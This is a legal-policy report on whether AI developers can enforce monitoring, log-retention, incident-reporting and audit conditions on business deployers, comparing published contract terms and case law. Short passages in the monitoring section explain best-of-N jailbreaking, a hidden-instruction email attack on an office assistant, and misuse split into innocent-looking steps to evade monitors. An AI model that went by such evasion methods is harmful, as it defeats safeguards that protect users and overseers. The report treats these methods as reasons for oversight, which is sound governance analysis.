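# Enforceability of AI developers' monitoring, logging and incident-reporting conditions on deployers

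## The parties, the conditions and what "enforceable" means

The company that trains an advanced AI model (the developer) usually keeps it on its own servers or a cloud company's. It sells access over the internet to businesses and public bodies (deployers), which use the model in their own work or build it into products. Some terms of access deal with price and ownership, while others require the deployer to accept monitoring, keep logs, answer questions, allow evaluation or report incidents. These duties are the access conditions discussed here. Whether a developer can hold a deployer to them depends on contract law, legislation and engineering.

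The idea predates the current models. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* that companies selling AI over the internet look for signs of misuse in their customers' usage patterns. They also foresaw the objections that customers might not accept monitoring and that it might increase the seller's liability. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommended in *Deployment corrections* that developers keep control over access and use their contracts to establish a right to restrict a model after release, for some or all users.

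### The chain from developer to end user

A deployer can buy from the developer directly or through a cloud company acting as a reseller, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. The end users are the deployer's staff, its customers and sometimes its customers' customers. When there is a reseller, one contract links it to the developer, another links it to the deployer, and a third links the deployer to the end user. Only some of these chains also include a direct contract between developer and deployer. This matters a great deal for enforcement because a contract generally gives rights only to the parties who made it.

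On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models, the seller varies by model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Claude's developer, Anthropic, as its seller, so a deployer that uses Claude there agrees to Anthropic's own terms. AWS itself sells the Qwen models that Alibaba develops. In both cases, the deployer has a contract with AWS that makes the deployer responsible for all activity under its account, including what its end users do. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also permit use through a cloud platform only if the deployer complies with that platform's policies.

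In other chains, the developer has no direct contract with the deployer but still has a right to sue. For xAI's Grok models, some of Meta's Llama models and Black Forest Labs' models, Microsoft makes the developer a third-party beneficiary, meaning that it can enforce the contract without being a party to it. The Black Forest Labs terms also contain a flow-down clause, which requires the deployer to bind its own end users to terms at least as protective of the developer and to cut off any user who breaks them.

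In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, Microsoft treats Anthropic as a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under its oversight. Microsoft's terms govern, and in January 2026 Microsoft retired an earlier option to use Claude under Anthropic's separate commercial terms. So a deployer may have a contract with Anthropic on one platform and none on another, for much the same model. A deployer can enter such a chain of contracts without negotiating, and the person who accepts the terms may well be an engineer. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that on the first deployment on Microsoft's model platform, someone reviews the marketplace terms, selects an industry and clicks to agree.

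### Five kinds of access condition

*Monitoring by the developer* means that the developer, or a reseller acting for it, stores prompts and outputs for a time and searches them for misuse. The safety argument is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since June 2026. Its policy, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each of 300 variations has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A reviewer who saw the requests one at a time would find mostly unremarkable refusals. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be even harder to spot, since each step, such as translating an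 email or sorting files, may be innocent on its own. Anthropic gives no figure for how much misuse retention catches, so the argument rests on how such attacks work rather than on a measured benefit.

*Logging by the deployer* covers what the developer cannot see. A deployer usually builds its own software around the model to assemble prompts, pass outputs to other programs and act on the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to explain a failure in such a system: the prompts, any outside text the model read, its reasoning traces and outputs, its tool calls and any resulting errors, all with times and version numbers. The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data. The public advisories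 describe what happened, but without the logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied.

Developers need deployers to *answer information requests* because the other evidence is weak. Javadi and colleagues stress that a usage pattern is often only an indication of misuse. A security firm testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into one may send the same prompts, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask who the customer is and what the work is for. After an incident, requests also help limit disclosure of the personal data in logs. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted extracts in the first report and have developers and deployers hand over fuller records only when an investigator requests them.

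*Allowing evaluation or audit* lets the developer, or someone it appoints, test the deployer's system or inspect the deployer's records and controls. Tests before release mostly examine the model by itself. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that deployed models sit inside longer pipelines, where the data shift, users adapt and new uses appear. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same surrounding software raised one model to the top of the scale on one measure and left another unchanged. If that holds generally, even thorough tests of the model cannot show a developer how a deployer's product behaves.

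An *incident-reporting* condition requires the deployer to tell the developer when something has gone wrong. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe that the signs of an incident are scattered among developers, cloud companies, deployers and the people affected, so no single actor sees them all. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers incidents in running cloud services, not specifically injuries to people, so it is only a rough guide to how much a developer would miss without reports.

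### A sample clause

The following clause and the firm it binds are invented. The firm makes health software and has 60 employees. It spends $400,000 a year on a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, which it buys through a reseller. It has customers in Germany, England and California, and its logs contain patients' data. The clause stands in the developer's standard terms, which the developer wrote in advance for many customers and offers without individual negotiation:

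> Customer shall (a) keep logs of its use of the Model for 30 days; (b) report any Serious Incident to Developer within 72 hours of becoming aware of it; and (c) allow Developer, or a person Developer appoints, to evaluate Customer's deployed system up to twice a year. "Serious Incident" means an event in which use of the Model directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health.

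The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes near misses, as well as harm to property, infrastructure and fundamental rights, which the EU AI Act does count as serious incidents. Legislators have not settled on one definition or deadline, as Sidhu and colleagues show. The AI Act's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, covers "critical safety incidents", which include some deceptive behaviour by a model even before anyone is hurt. Its deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The sample clause's 72-hour deadline matches none of these.

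### Three senses of "enforceable"

A lawyer who calls a term enforceable usually means that it *binds*: it is part of a contract with the right parties, and no rule of law strikes it out. A litigator may also mean that a court or arbitrator would give a *remedy* worth having if the other side broke the term. A safety team is likely to want to know whether deployers *obey* the term in practice, and to care about the other two senses only insofar as they affect that.

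One of the three can easily hold without the others. Suppose the health-software firm deletes its logs after a week because it would rather not hold patients' data. Even if the clause binds the firm and the deletion plainly breaches it, the developer probably can't prove a financial loss, so a claim for compensation would bring in little. Or suppose the firm has a good argument that the clause never bound it. It may still keep the logs for the full 30 days, because losing the model would cost it more than storage does.

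Developers already do much of their enforcement without going to court. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts from July to December 2025, which shows how readily a developer can act on its own judgment. However, the total is poor evidence about deployers because it does not separate bans under Anthropic's commercial terms from bans under its consumer terms.

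### What a technical gate can and cannot do

A technical gate is a setting required for a model to accept requests. AWS's *Data retention* documentation for Bedrock describes the clearest example. Each customer account has a retention mode. The modes range from no retention, through retention under the model's default policy, to retention with human review by AWS, and a mode left over from an earlier arrangement is more permissive still. Bedrock applies the mode set for the project, or if there is none, the mode set for the account in that region, or otherwise the model's default. Each model has a minimum mode, and if the mode applied is below it, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error. Anthropic's most capable models on Bedrock require the review mode, so a customer that has neither chosen it nor obtained an exemption gets no output from them. In that mode, AWS keeps prompts and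 outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not share them with Anthropic.

The gate works without a court and would work just as well if the written term behind it were void, so it can secure obedience without a binding term or a remedy. It also helps with the legal question, because AWS treats a customer that selects the review mode as having instructed it to retain the data. A developer that later had to prove consent could point to a dated change in the account's settings.

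But a gate controls only the traffic that passes through it. Say the firm's software drops an allergy from a summary of a patient's record, a nurse relies on the summary, and the patient ends up in intensive care. The prompt and the output both look ordinary. The hospital knows about the harm, and the firm knows once the hospital complains, but the developer can't detect it from the traffic to the model. The developer could require the firm to tick a box each month confirming that it has had no serious incidents, and block access until it did. That would ensure that the firm ticked the box, but not that the confirmation was true. For a duty to report what only the deployer can see, the developer has to rely on the deployer's promise, which is enforceable only in the first two senses.

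The remaining conditions fall between these cases. A reseller can store the prompts and outputs itself, which covers part of the logging, but the records of what the deployer's software did with an output stay on the deployer's machines. A developer can also suspend access until a deployer answers a question or lets an evaluator in. This puts pressure on the deployer, who can still answer badly or show the evaluator a system tidied up for the visit.

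All of this assumes the model stays on servers the developer or a reseller controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer then has no central point from which to observe use and cannot recall the model. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their proposals for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them.

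### Breach, remedies and licence conditions

A *breach* is a failure to do what the contract requires, when it requires it. If the firm learns of a serious incident on Monday morning and reports it on Friday, it has breached part (b) of the sample clause, even if the delay hurt nobody.

*Damages* are money meant to put the other party where it would have been had the deployer kept to the contract, so a breach that caused no provable loss leads to little or no payment. Contracts often cap the amount as well. The Anthropic terms that AWS publishes for Bedrock limit most claims to the fees of the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, the sample firm would risk at most about $400,000 for the breach itself.

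An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing something, such as an order to preserve logs that a deployer is about to delete. In England and the United States, someone who disobeys an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court. For most access conditions, an injunction would be more useful to a developer than money, if the developer learns of the problem in time to apply for one.

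*Termination* ends the contract and the deployer's access. Many contracts allow it only for a serious ("material") breach, after notice and a chance to fix it. *Suspension* cuts off access while the contract continues, and a developer can often impose it sooner and on less evidence.

The last distinction is between a promise and a condition of a licence. A licence is permission to use something that belongs to someone else. If the deployer promises to keep logs and fails to, it has broken a contract, but its permission continues until someone ends it. If keeping logs is a condition of the licence, the permission lasts only as long as the deployer keeps them. If the deployer uses the model after that, the owner may be able to sue for infringement of its intellectual property as well as for breach, often with stronger remedies. An access condition, as the term is used here, can be either a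 promise or a condition of the licence. The Black Forest Labs terms on Microsoft's platform come close to the second, because all licences end automatically if the deployer breaches. Making logging a condition of the licence may add little when the model runs on someone else's servers. A deployer that only sends prompts and receives answers never copies the model, so it is hard to say which of the developer's rights it would infringe by continuing to send prompts after the licence ends.

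## What current terms require of deployers

Developers publish standard terms for business customers and revise them often. OpenAI's main contract, the Services Agreement, sets out the customer's general duties, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, add rules for particular products. OpenAI issued a version of the Services Agreement dated May 1, 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, so a deployer should check the 2025 clauses against it. SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) now sells xAI's Grok models to businesses, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) date from October 27. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated, but ConductAtlas gives June 17, 2025 as their effective date.

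| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Commercial terms of June 2025; retention rule of June 2026 | Agreement of May 2025 (since replaced); service terms of November 2026 | October 2026 |
| Monitoring by the developer | Yes; storage is compulsory for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yes, to enforce policies and prevent abuse | Yes, to check compliance |
| Logging by the deployer | No duty | No duty | No duty to keep logs, but a duty to hand over relevant ones after a suspected breach |
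| Information requests | Yes, if reasonable and in support of the usage policy | No general duty | After a suspected breach |
| Evaluation or audit | No duty | No duty | "Access", on reasonable request, after a suspected breach |
| Incident reporting | Compromised account or attack | Unauthorised access | Suspected breach, lost credentials, unauthorised access or use |
| Main sanctions | Suspension on reasonable belief; termination | Suspension; termination if a material breach goes unfixed for 30 days | Blocking without notice; suspension, usually after two business days to fix the problem; termination |

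### Monitoring and Anthropic's 30-day rule

All three developers reserve a right to monitor. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI may use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. SpaceXSI may monitor usage for compliance and takes a licence to store and process prompts and outputs for safety operations. It normally deletes them within 30 days after a session ends, but can keep what it reasonably needs for safety or to investigate a suspected violation. SpaceXSI's customers can choose *zero data retention*, under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, subject to stated exceptions.

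Anthropic stopped routinely offering that choice for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. An archived version of its Service Specific Terms permits Anthropic to store customers' inputs to and outputs from its "Covered Models", along with other data about how customers use them, and to check all of it for safety. The clause overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention. The Service Specific Terms also prevail over Anthropic's Commercial Terms where the two conflict, so a deployer cannot rely on more favourable wording in the latter. Most of the practical detail is on support pages, which Anthropic can edit more easily than a contract.

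Anthropic decides which models the policies cover. Its *Covered Models* describes these models as a substantial step up in capability that creates elevated risk if misused, but gives no test score or other measurable threshold. By November 9, 2026, the list had six entries: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable, which is on general sale, and the same three versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. The policies apply to a model on every platform as soon as Anthropic adds it to the list. Other Claude models keep their existing settings, so a deployer can avoid the policies by using a less capable model.

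The rule changed nothing for most business customers, because Anthropic already stored their prompts and outputs. It affects organisations that had zero data retention, whether they buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. A direct customer can limit the rule's reach by switching on retention in only one workspace, a separate area within its account. On Foundry, this requires a separate Azure subscription. If the sample firm used Claude, it could send patients' records to an older model and use Fable only for work that involves no patient data, but it would then lose the better model for its most important task.

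*What Anthropic keeps, and where.* Anthropic's support page on retention refers to prompts and outputs, while the contract adds "other data" about the customer's use, which could include details such as times and account information. Anthropic holds the data itself when the deployer buys directly or through Claude Platform on AWS, which is separate from Bedrock. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company keeps the data and is also the data processor, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. If a deployer has to tell its own customers who holds their data, the answer therefore depends on the platform.

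Automated systems assess all the retained data. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the data, but a small set of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled path, for example when an automated system has flagged something as potentially harmful. Anthropic gives flagging only as an example, so reviewers may also get access on other grounds. A log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. The log is of little use to a deployer who cannot see it, and only eligible organisations can add their own audit logs or encryption keys that they control.

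The support pages differ slightly on when data may be kept longer than 30 days. According to the page on retention, Anthropic deletes data automatically after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. *Covered Models* gives the period as "at least 30 days", with exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties. A flag is presumably much easier to trigger than an investigation. A pharmacist's question about lethal doses might be flagged, for example. Neither page sets a maximum period for data under an exception. This may matter more to the sample firm than the 30 days themselves, because it could not promise a German hospital a date by which every record would be gone.

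The sanction is a technical block on access, like the one on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that covered models are unavailable under zero data retention unless Anthropic has expressly authorised it for the organisation.

Anthropic allowed exceptions after discussions with more than 100 customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system, which was to arrive in phases from autumn 2026, that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. In the meantime, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw this option, including in response to misuse, and its usage policy and real-time filters still apply. The sample firm sells its software to hospitals, which does not look like internal use. It might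 still qualify, because Anthropic lets the providers of certain products built on Claude offer the option to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's right to ask questions and to suspend

Under Anthropic's Commercial Terms, customers "must cooperate with reasonable requests for information" that support compliance with the usage policy, including requests to verify who the customer is and how it uses the service. This duty was already in an older version of the terms, when the usage policy was still called the Acceptable Use Policy. It also appears in the version for US government buyers who purchase Anthropic's models through the reseller Carahsoft. The government version fixes the Service Specific Terms as they stood when the order began, whereas Anthropic can change its ordinary commercial terms by posting an update, which normally takes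 effect after 30 days.

Under the clause, a request must be reasonable, be for information, and support compliance with the usage policy. Suppose Anthropic hears about the patient whose allergy the sample firm's software left out of a summary. It could certainly ask who the firm's customers are and what the summaries are for. It could probably also ask whether a clinician checks them, if the usage policy covers medical uses. A demand for the patient's full record would be much harder to justify. So would a demand to test the firm's product, because that goes well beyond asking for information. The clause also sets no deadline. Most importantly, the firm has no duty to volunteer anything, so Anthropic has to know enough to ask.

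If the firm ignored the request, Anthropic's quickest response would be to suspend the firm's access. It may do so if it "reasonably believes or determines" that there is a risk to the service or an attack on it, that the law prohibits it from providing the service, or that the customer or one of its users is using the service in violation of certain sections of the terms. Anthropic therefore does not have to prove a violation first. It may also suspend access if providing the service would become materially more expensive. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, though not necessarily in advance, and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible after the customer has fixed the problem. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses during the suspension.

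It is unclear whether silence counts as a violation. The duty to cooperate is in one of the listed sections, so Anthropic could argue that a firm that keeps sending prompts while refusing to answer is using the service in violation of that section. The firm could reply that "using the Services" refers to what it does with the model, not to how it handles correspondence. In practice, Anthropic would not need to win this argument, because it can end the contract without any reason on 30 days' notice.

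The other two developers give deployers somewhat more protection against a sudden loss of access. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates the agreement or its policies, but must make reasonable efforts to give notice beforehand unless the situation requires otherwise. In a security emergency, it must also try to keep the suspension narrow. SpaceXSI must usually give a deployer at least two business days to fix a problem before suspending access, but not in cases of urgent security risk, illegal activity, imminent harm to its systems or other customers, or a repeated material violation. It can also block particular prompts or outputs without notice, which may be nearly as disruptive as a suspension for a product that depends on them.

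### Security notices and the supervision of agents

The reporting duty common to all three companies is about account security. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer must promptly notify OpenAI if it learns of unauthorised access to its account or the services. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, also covered unauthorised *use*. If a hospital employee with a valid login used the sample firm's product to forge prescriptions, that would be unauthorised use, but perhaps not unauthorised access. SpaceXSI's terms still cover both and require immediate written notice. Anthropic's customers must promptly report a compromised account, or a malicious attack on it that might affect the service.

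All these duties protect the developer's service. They would do little for the patient with the allergy, because the product failed while an authorised nurse was using it as the firm intended, with no stolen password or attack involved.

OpenAI's November 2026 service terms come closer to addressing safety in use. They include a section on "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, and related features that can act on a customer's behalf. The customer is responsible for what the agents do and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting clear instructions and limits and reviewing the agents' actions and communications. This standard could require more oversight from a hospital than from someone booking a restaurant, but the terms don't specify how much review is enough.

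The duty to review an agent's actions does not seem to imply a duty to log them. Review would be hard without some record, but a customer could watch the agent work and keep none. The section also does not require anyone to tell OpenAI when an agent causes harm. If an agent makes a mistaken purchase, the customer must promptly raise the error with its bank or payment provider. The section concerns OpenAI's own agent features, so it may not apply to a deployer that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model.

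Under the service terms, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to see logs of their staff's use, but this provision does not require the deployer to consult those logs.

### SpaceXSI's duty to report suspected breaches

SpaceXSI's terms contain the broadest reporting duty of the three. If either side suspects that the customer, its staff or its end users have breached the section on restrictions and obligations, it must promptly notify the other. Both must cooperate in good faith to investigate and fix the problem, including by "providing relevant logs, records, or access as reasonably requested". The customer must also cut off an offending user's access at SpaceXSI's reasonable request. The same section contains a flow-down clause.

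In April 2025, xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* required each side to report a suspected breach only if it resulted from end users' activity. The reporting clause mentioned cooperation and the suspension of accounts, but not logs, records or access. By October 2026, deployers also had to report their own suspected breaches. The suspension clause became more lenient over the same period. In 2025 xAI could suspend access immediately for a material violation, whereas most customers now get two business days first.

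A breach of the rules triggers the duty to report, whether or not anyone is hurt. If a user of the sample firm's product tried to get instructions for making a nerve agent and the model refused, the firm would probably have to report the attempt, assuming the acceptable use policy forbids it. In the case of the missing allergy, nobody broke the rules, so the firm would have nothing to report, even with a patient in intensive care. The sample clause would reverse both results, because it covers death and serious harm to health and excludes near misses.

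SpaceXSI's clause also depends on logs that the deployer may not have. Customers must hand over relevant logs, but no provision requires them to create logs or keep them for a set time. This gap would be especially wide for the sample firm, because SpaceXSI's customers promise not to intentionally submit personal data except through its zero-data-retention service. Customers that handle health information protected by US law must also sign a further agreement. In the zero-data-retention service, SpaceXSI deletes prompts and outputs once it has delivered the response, or within an hour of processing if that is sooner, and keeps no copy even for safety purposes. If someone misused the firm's product, the firm's own logs might be the only record, and the firm would have been free to delete them unless another law or contract required it to keep them.

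For the same patients' data, Anthropic requires retention with its most capable models unless an exception applies, while SpaceXSI insists on retaining nothing itself. Anthropic wants to find misuse that only shows up across many requests, and SpaceXSI wants to avoid holding sensitive data that it would have to protect and produce on demand. A deployer that switches between the two cannot simply reuse its privacy notices and its promises to hospitals.

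### Logs, harm reports and evaluators

Anthropic's Commercial Terms, OpenAI's 2025 Services Agreement and 2026 service terms, and SpaceXSI's 2026 terms do not oblige a deployer to keep its own logs for a set period, to report harm that the model has caused, or to admit an evaluator when no breach is suspected. Each developer also incorporates a separate acceptable use policy, and some customers have an order form with its own terms. A deployer should read those too before concluding that it has no such duty.

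All three parts of the sample clause therefore go further than these three companies' standard terms. Part (a) requires 30 days of logs, while SpaceXSI only requires deployers to hand over whatever exists. Part (b) requires deployers to report serious harm within 72 hours, while the closest equivalents are prompt notice of a broken rule or a compromised account. Part (c) allows two evaluations a year without any suspicion of a breach, whereas SpaceXSI can ask for access only after a suspected one.

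It is unclear why developers ask for so little. They may have dealt with harm through indemnities instead, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Under both SpaceXSI's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must cover third-party claims related to its own product. If the patient sued SpaceXSI over the missing allergy, the sample firm would have to defend the claim and pay any losses. This protects the developer financially even if it never learns what went wrong. Developers might even prefer not to receive reports, if knowing about a fault made it harder to deny responsibility for the next accident. Javadi and colleagues raised a similar worry about monitoring.

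Unpublished contracts may impose stricter duties. Large customers negotiate their terms, and Anthropic releases its Mythos models only to approved partners, who may have accepted duties beyond the standard terms. The absence of a duty from published terms is good evidence that small deployers do not have that duty, since they mostly accept the standard terms unchanged, but it is weaker evidence for banks, governments and other large buyers.

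### What studies of AI terms have counted

Researchers have compared AI companies' terms on a larger scale, though mostly to answer other questions. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Twelve of the developers released the weights of their main models. Klyman listed every use the policies prohibited, in 127 categories, and marked which policies explicitly mentioned each one. Twenty-six policies prohibited misinformation or disinformation and 26 prohibited harassment or abuse, but only eight mentioned medical advice and seven mentioned weapons.

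Anthropic's right to question deployers extends as far as its usage policy, which had the longest list of prohibited uses in Klyman's sample. It listed 69, compared with 46 each for OpenAI and Cohere and 14 for Writer. The more uses a policy prohibits, the more a developer has reason to ask about. These counts partly reflect drafting style, because a policy got a mark for a category only if it used nearly identical language. A short policy with a broad ban on harmful content would score low even if it prohibited just as much. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, so a deployer cannot tell from published information how often developers ask such questions.

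Newman and Sawicki's *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) examines the terms of 86 products. They started with 101, taken from a venture capital firm's list of the most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. One product shut down, and they excluded 14 others. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two of them reviewed each set, and Newman and Sawicki resolved any differences.

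In the study, 73 of the 86 sets of terms (84.9%) gave the company a non-exclusive licence to material that users submit. About half (51%) required arbitration, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online terms in other industries. Most important for access conditions, the overwhelming majority let the company, but not the user, change the terms at any time. A company could therefore later add a logging duty to terms that a deployer accepted without one.

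But the study is a poor guide to the terms business deployers face. Its 14 exclusions include the AI cloud services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and four business products whose sellers typically rely heavily on private documents alongside any public terms. The researchers coded clauses on copyright and disputes, not on monitoring, logging or incident reports, so their percentages cannot show how common any of the five access conditions is.

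Sidhu and colleagues come closer to the subject, but they surveyed safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage serious risks, rather than contracts. Of 11 developers, seven explicitly described monitoring users and six described monitoring outputs. Six had channels that let people report problems but did not require them to. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described a way to trace or follow what happens after a model or its output leaves the company.

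The survey also shows that one type of document can mislead when read alone. Sidhu and colleagues found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, although Anthropic's contract terms let it store and review what customers do with its most capable models. They caution that published frameworks do not reflect all of developers' internal practices. A deployer has to start with the contract to learn what a developer may do with its data or demand from it.

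## Whether the condition is part of the contract

A published condition binds a deployer only if it is part of a contract that the developer can enforce. The terms usually specify which law decides this. Anthropic's Commercial Terms apply California law to most customers, but Irish law to those in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, who contract with Anthropic's Irish company. An English deployer that buys directly would therefore argue its case under Irish law, where English decisions are persuasive but not binding.

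### Signing, clicking and simply using the model

A signature is the safest proof of agreement. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print on an order form for a cigarette machine because she had signed it, even though she had not read it. US courts generally apply the same rule.

Most deployers accept the developer's terms by clicking. The law firm Hunton's *It's a Wrap* summarises how US courts treat four ways of presenting terms online. Courts routinely enforce *clickwrap*, where the user expressly accepts the terms by ticking a box or pressing a button, and usually enforce *scrollwrap*, where the user must scroll through the terms first. They consistently refuse to enforce *browsewrap*, where the company treats browsing the site as acceptance. In *sign-in wrap*, a notice links to the terms and warns users that they will accept them by doing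 something else, such as creating an account. Courts often enforce sign-in wrap, but the outcome depends on the details.

The four categories come from *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that ClassPass could not hold a customer to terms linked from its sign-up screens. Seven weeks later, the court ruled the same way in *Godun v. JustAnswer* because the notice was not conspicuous enough and the user had not clearly agreed. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, one of the judges urged the court to rethink its approach. Goldman (2026), in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation*, argues that the two rulings virtually ensured that common sign-in wraps would fail, yet the trial judge in a newer ClassPass case seems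 to have been more lenient.

Those cases protected consumers, and courts expect more of businesses. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried a database of website owners every day, and each reply came with terms of use. Although Verio never clicked to accept the terms, the federal appeals court in New York held it to them because it kept querying the database after it knew what they were. A deployer whose software sends thousands of requests a day, under terms its staff have seen, is in much the same position. English courts also hold people to terms they accept by clicking without reading. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), the court did so even though the person who clicked was a consumer playing the lottery online.

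Anthropic's terms take effect when the customer first consents or first gets access, whichever is earlier. This clause can't bind a business that never had notice of the terms, because the business didn't agree to the clause either. But a deployer needs an account, so someone probably clicked to accept the terms. A better defence is that this person, perhaps a junior engineer, had no authority to commit the company. Anthropic forbids anyone without legal authority from accepting for an organisation, but that rule doesn't give the engineer authority. The defence weakens once the company knows about the contract and keeps using the model and paying the bills, because a court can treat that as approval of the engineer's acceptance.

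### Linked policies and conflicting documents

Access conditions are often in a policy that the main contract only links to. Under *Shaw v. Regents of the University of California* (1997), a California case, such a policy becomes part of the contract only if the contract refers to it clearly, the drafter calls the other party's attention to the reference, the other party consents, and the policy is known or easily available to both.

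Anthropic's Commercial Terms name and link to the usage policy and the Service Specific Terms, which should be enough to make both part of the contract with a customer that accepted the main terms. The Commercial Terms do not name the support pages on data retention, and that omission could hurt the deployer more than Anthropic. The clause on Covered Models in Anthropic's later Service Specific Terms sets no time limit on retention, and the 30-day period comes from the support pages. A deployer that wanted to enforce deletion on day 31 would have to find the promise in a document that is part of the contract, perhaps the data processing addendum.

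English law requires more notice when a linked term is onerous or unusual. In *Blu-Sky Solutions v Be Caring* (2021), which is close to a deployer's situation, a social care company ordered mobile phone connections on a form that referred to terms on the supplier's website. It cancelled, and the supplier claimed a £180,000 cancellation charge under those terms. The High Court accepted that the website terms in general were part of the contract, but not the cancellation charge, because the supplier had not fairly drawn attention to it. A thirty-day logging requirement would probably not count as onerous. A right to test a deployer's product twice a year might well count as unusual, because Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI have no such right in their standard terms. A developer that wants this right should put it on the order page.

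When documents conflict, courts look first for a clause that ranks them. National Law Review's *From “Service Improvement” to AI Exploitation* (2026) advises customers to include a clause putting the negotiated agreement above any linked or online terms. Without one, courts tend to give negotiated wording more weight than standard wording, but that may not protect an informal promise. Anthropic's terms supersede all other understandings about the services, and apart from Anthropic's own updates, only a document signed by both sides can amend them. A salesperson's email promising zero data retention would not meet that requirement. The UK Supreme Court enforced a similar signature requirement in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), but left some room for an exception where one party had relied on the other's assurances.

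### Conditions added later

A developer that wants to add a condition to an existing contract normally needs the deployer's agreement. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a customer had not accepted a phone company's revised contract, posted on its website, by continuing to make calls. He had no notice of the change and no duty to keep checking the website. The university in *Shaw* had made its patent policy part of a professor's contract, so it still owed him the old royalty share after revising the policy to reduce inventors' royalties.

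Most AI companies' terms include a clause that lets the company change them, but one that is too broad can undermine the contract. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a Texas federal court refused to enforce an arbitration clause because Blockbuster could change it at any time, even for disputes that had already arisen. The court called Blockbuster's promise to arbitrate *illusory*, meaning that it committed the company to nothing.

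*Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) is a more serious obstacle to a new logging or evaluation duty. The bank's contract allowed it to change its terms, and it used this right to add compulsory arbitration through an insert in customers' bills. A California appeal court held that the duty of good faith limited this right. The bank could change terms on subjects that the original contract covered or that customers could have anticipated, but could not add an entirely new kind of term.

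Anthropic's change clause deals with the problems in *Douglas* and *Harris* reasonably well. Updates usually take effect after 30 days and do not apply retroactively. Anthropic also undertakes to email customers when it updates its main commercial documents, though its list of those documents does not include the support pages. *Badie* is harder to satisfy. Anthropic's customers already have to answer reasonable questions about their use of the service, so they could perhaps anticipate a modest duty to report misuse, but they had much less reason to expect to have to admit an inspector.

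These cases all involved consumers. A court might protect a business less, particularly one that can leave at any time, as Anthropic's customers can. An arbitrator, who would decide most disputes under Anthropic's terms, might also apply the cases less strictly.

In England, a change to a contract generally needs agreement and something given in return, unless the contract contains a power to make changes. The Court of Appeal said in *Wandsworth v D'Silva* (1998), an employment case, that such a power needs clear language. In *Paragon Finance v Nash* (2001), it added that a lender with a power to vary interest rates could not use it dishonestly, arbitrarily or for an improper purpose. A developer that adds a logging duty after a real incident should easily meet that standard, but one that adds it to learn which customers are building rival products might not. The law on unfair terms separately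 determines whether the change clause is fair.

### Did the June 2026 rule override zero-retention agreements?

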